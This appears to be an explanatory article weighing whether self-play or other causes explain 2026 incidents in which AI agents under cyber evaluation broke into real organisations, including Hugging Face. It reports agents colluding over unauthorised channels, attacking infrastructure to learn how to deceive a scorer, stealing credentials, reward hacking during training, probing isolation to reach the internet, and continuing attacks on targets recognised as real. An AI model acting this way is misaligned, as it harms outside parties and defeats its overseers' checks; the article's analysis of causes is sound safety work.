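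## Did competitive training cause the 2026 break-ins by AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Smaller incidents at two other organisations came to light within weeks. The developers' accounts from July and August 2026 don't link the break-ins to self-play, although the agents damaged systems that were never their target, which we would expect if competitive training makes AI systems more aggressive in security tasks. OpenAI's simpler explanation for the attack on Hugging Face is that training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by overstepping their limits.

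### What would link a break-in to self-play?

Four kinds of evidence would link an incident to self-play or another form of competitive training.

1. The model trained against an opponent that changed in response to it.
2. The developers co-trained the two sides, updating each against the other in the same run.
3. The behaviour became more frequent or more serious during training, ideally in step with the opponent's progress.
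4. An otherwise identical model that trained without the opponent shows less of the behaviour.

The only direct way to test whether an opponent made a model aggressive is to remove the opponent from training. Showing that the model had an opponent isn't enough. Neither is showing that it became more aggressive during training, because a model gets better at whatever earns reward, with or without an opponent.

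Suppose developers train three versions of a model on the same tasks for the same length of time. One faces an opponent that adapts, one faces an equally strong opponent that stays fixed, and one has no opponent. If they later overstep their limits in 6%, 2% and 2% of test runs, respectively, the opponent's adaptation caused the higher rate. If the rates are 6%, 6% and 2%, a strong opponent is enough to raise the rate, even if it doesn't adapt. If all three rates are 6%, something other than the opponent caused the overstepping.

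### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must turn a particular weakness in a program into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a flag, as in CyberArena. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

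The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

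Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't solve. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

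Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the assigned attacks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a scorer would examine records of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer in their written reasoning. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

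These figures are rough. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully.

As far as METR could establish, OpenAI never used the scorer the agents were trying to fool. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The attack therefore shows one of the four features of aggression, harm to others beyond what was necessary to win, although the agents apparently believed they needed more information.

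The attack also broke norms, and many agents recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

### How the main model was trained

OpenAI doesn't mention self-play, an opponent that learned, or co-training in its technical report. It describes the research model as trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities.

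This omission doesn't prove that the model never trained against an opponent. METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's published account. OpenAI also trains attackers against defenders in other work, such as GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but it was learning to resist them. It also ran only about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI doesn't state whether the research model trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

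OpenAI describes how ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded agents for overstepping. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. No safeguard like GPT-Red's validity checks prevented these rewards.

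OpenAI's researchers reviewed the training records and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their surroundings. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to exchange, rose sharply.

OpenAI provides only one of the four kinds of evidence, which is growth during training. We would expect the same growth even if the agents had never had an opponent, because some of the behaviour earned reward.

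Nobody has reported training the research model both with and without an opponent. OpenAI did compare ways of running its models after training, and in preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. That suggests the behaviour depends heavily on how people deploy a model, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

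Outsiders can't yet run the comparison, because OpenAI locked the research model away and METR couldn't query it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. They could then at least check whether the training included an opponent.

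### Why 1,200 agents aren't an opponent population

The ExploitGym test differed from AlphaStar's league, which grew to almost 900 players. In the league, one player's win was another's loss, and match results changed the networks of the players in training. The ExploitGym agents were copies of two models, with no reported training during the test, and one agent's success took nothing from the others. New tactics spread because agents read about them in messages, whereas population-based training spreads them by copying successful networks.

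The agents mostly helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could give the others useful information, sometimes after other agents pressed them to do so. METR didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Rivals would usually have lowered their own chances by helping one another.

The agents learned to use one another as helpers rather than opponents. This doesn't rule out competitive training, since the Capture the Flag agents learned teamwork by playing against other teams. But OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to other channels, which is a more direct explanation. Some of the research model's training also took place while agents could already exchange messages without permission, and training sometimes reinforced that behaviour.

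### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag.

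The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real, but didn't stop. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences, because this wasn't a controlled comparison.

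Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It doesn't mention self-play or give figures on whether the behaviour increased during training.

AISI found a similar problem in tests it ran from 25 to 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as stating that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm.

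According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The legal news service Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with roughly one break-in per 23,500 runs at Anthropic. But AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and the tasks and models differed, so Anthropic's lower rate doesn't show that its models were safer.

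### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Competitive training | An equally skilled model that trained without an adapting opponent oversteps less |
| Reward for success, without a penalty for overstepping | Overstepping grows during training even without an opponent, and shrinks if it costs reward |
| Unclear scope | Agents overstep less when their instructions state what is off limits |
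| Faulty isolation | Agents in a sealed environment make the same attempts, but can't harm anyone outside |
| Coordination among many agents | The same agents overstep less, or get less far, when they can't communicate |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For the Hugging Face attack, the reward explanation has the best support, because OpenAI found both the growth and examples of the rewards that could have caused it. The impossible tasks probably made the problem worse. They blocked the ordinary route, as the hiders' locked ramps did in hide-and-seek, which gave agents a reason to look for flaws even though no opponent had adapted. Retraining the model with a penalty for overstepping would be a stronger test. OpenAI plans to discourage such behaviour during training, but hasn't reported the results of a comparison.

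Unclear scope is a better explanation for the other two incidents. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. Confusion about scope also can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

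Coordination helps explain the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Among agents that were exchanging messages, participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found the first way in. METR believes the group did things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. But some agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the others, and Anthropic describes no coordination between its six runs.

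Faulty isolation explains how the agents reached real organisations, but not why they tried to. In May, OpenAI had given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get internet access by attacking software it was supposed to use for something else, but failed. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tried to break out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the internal network during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
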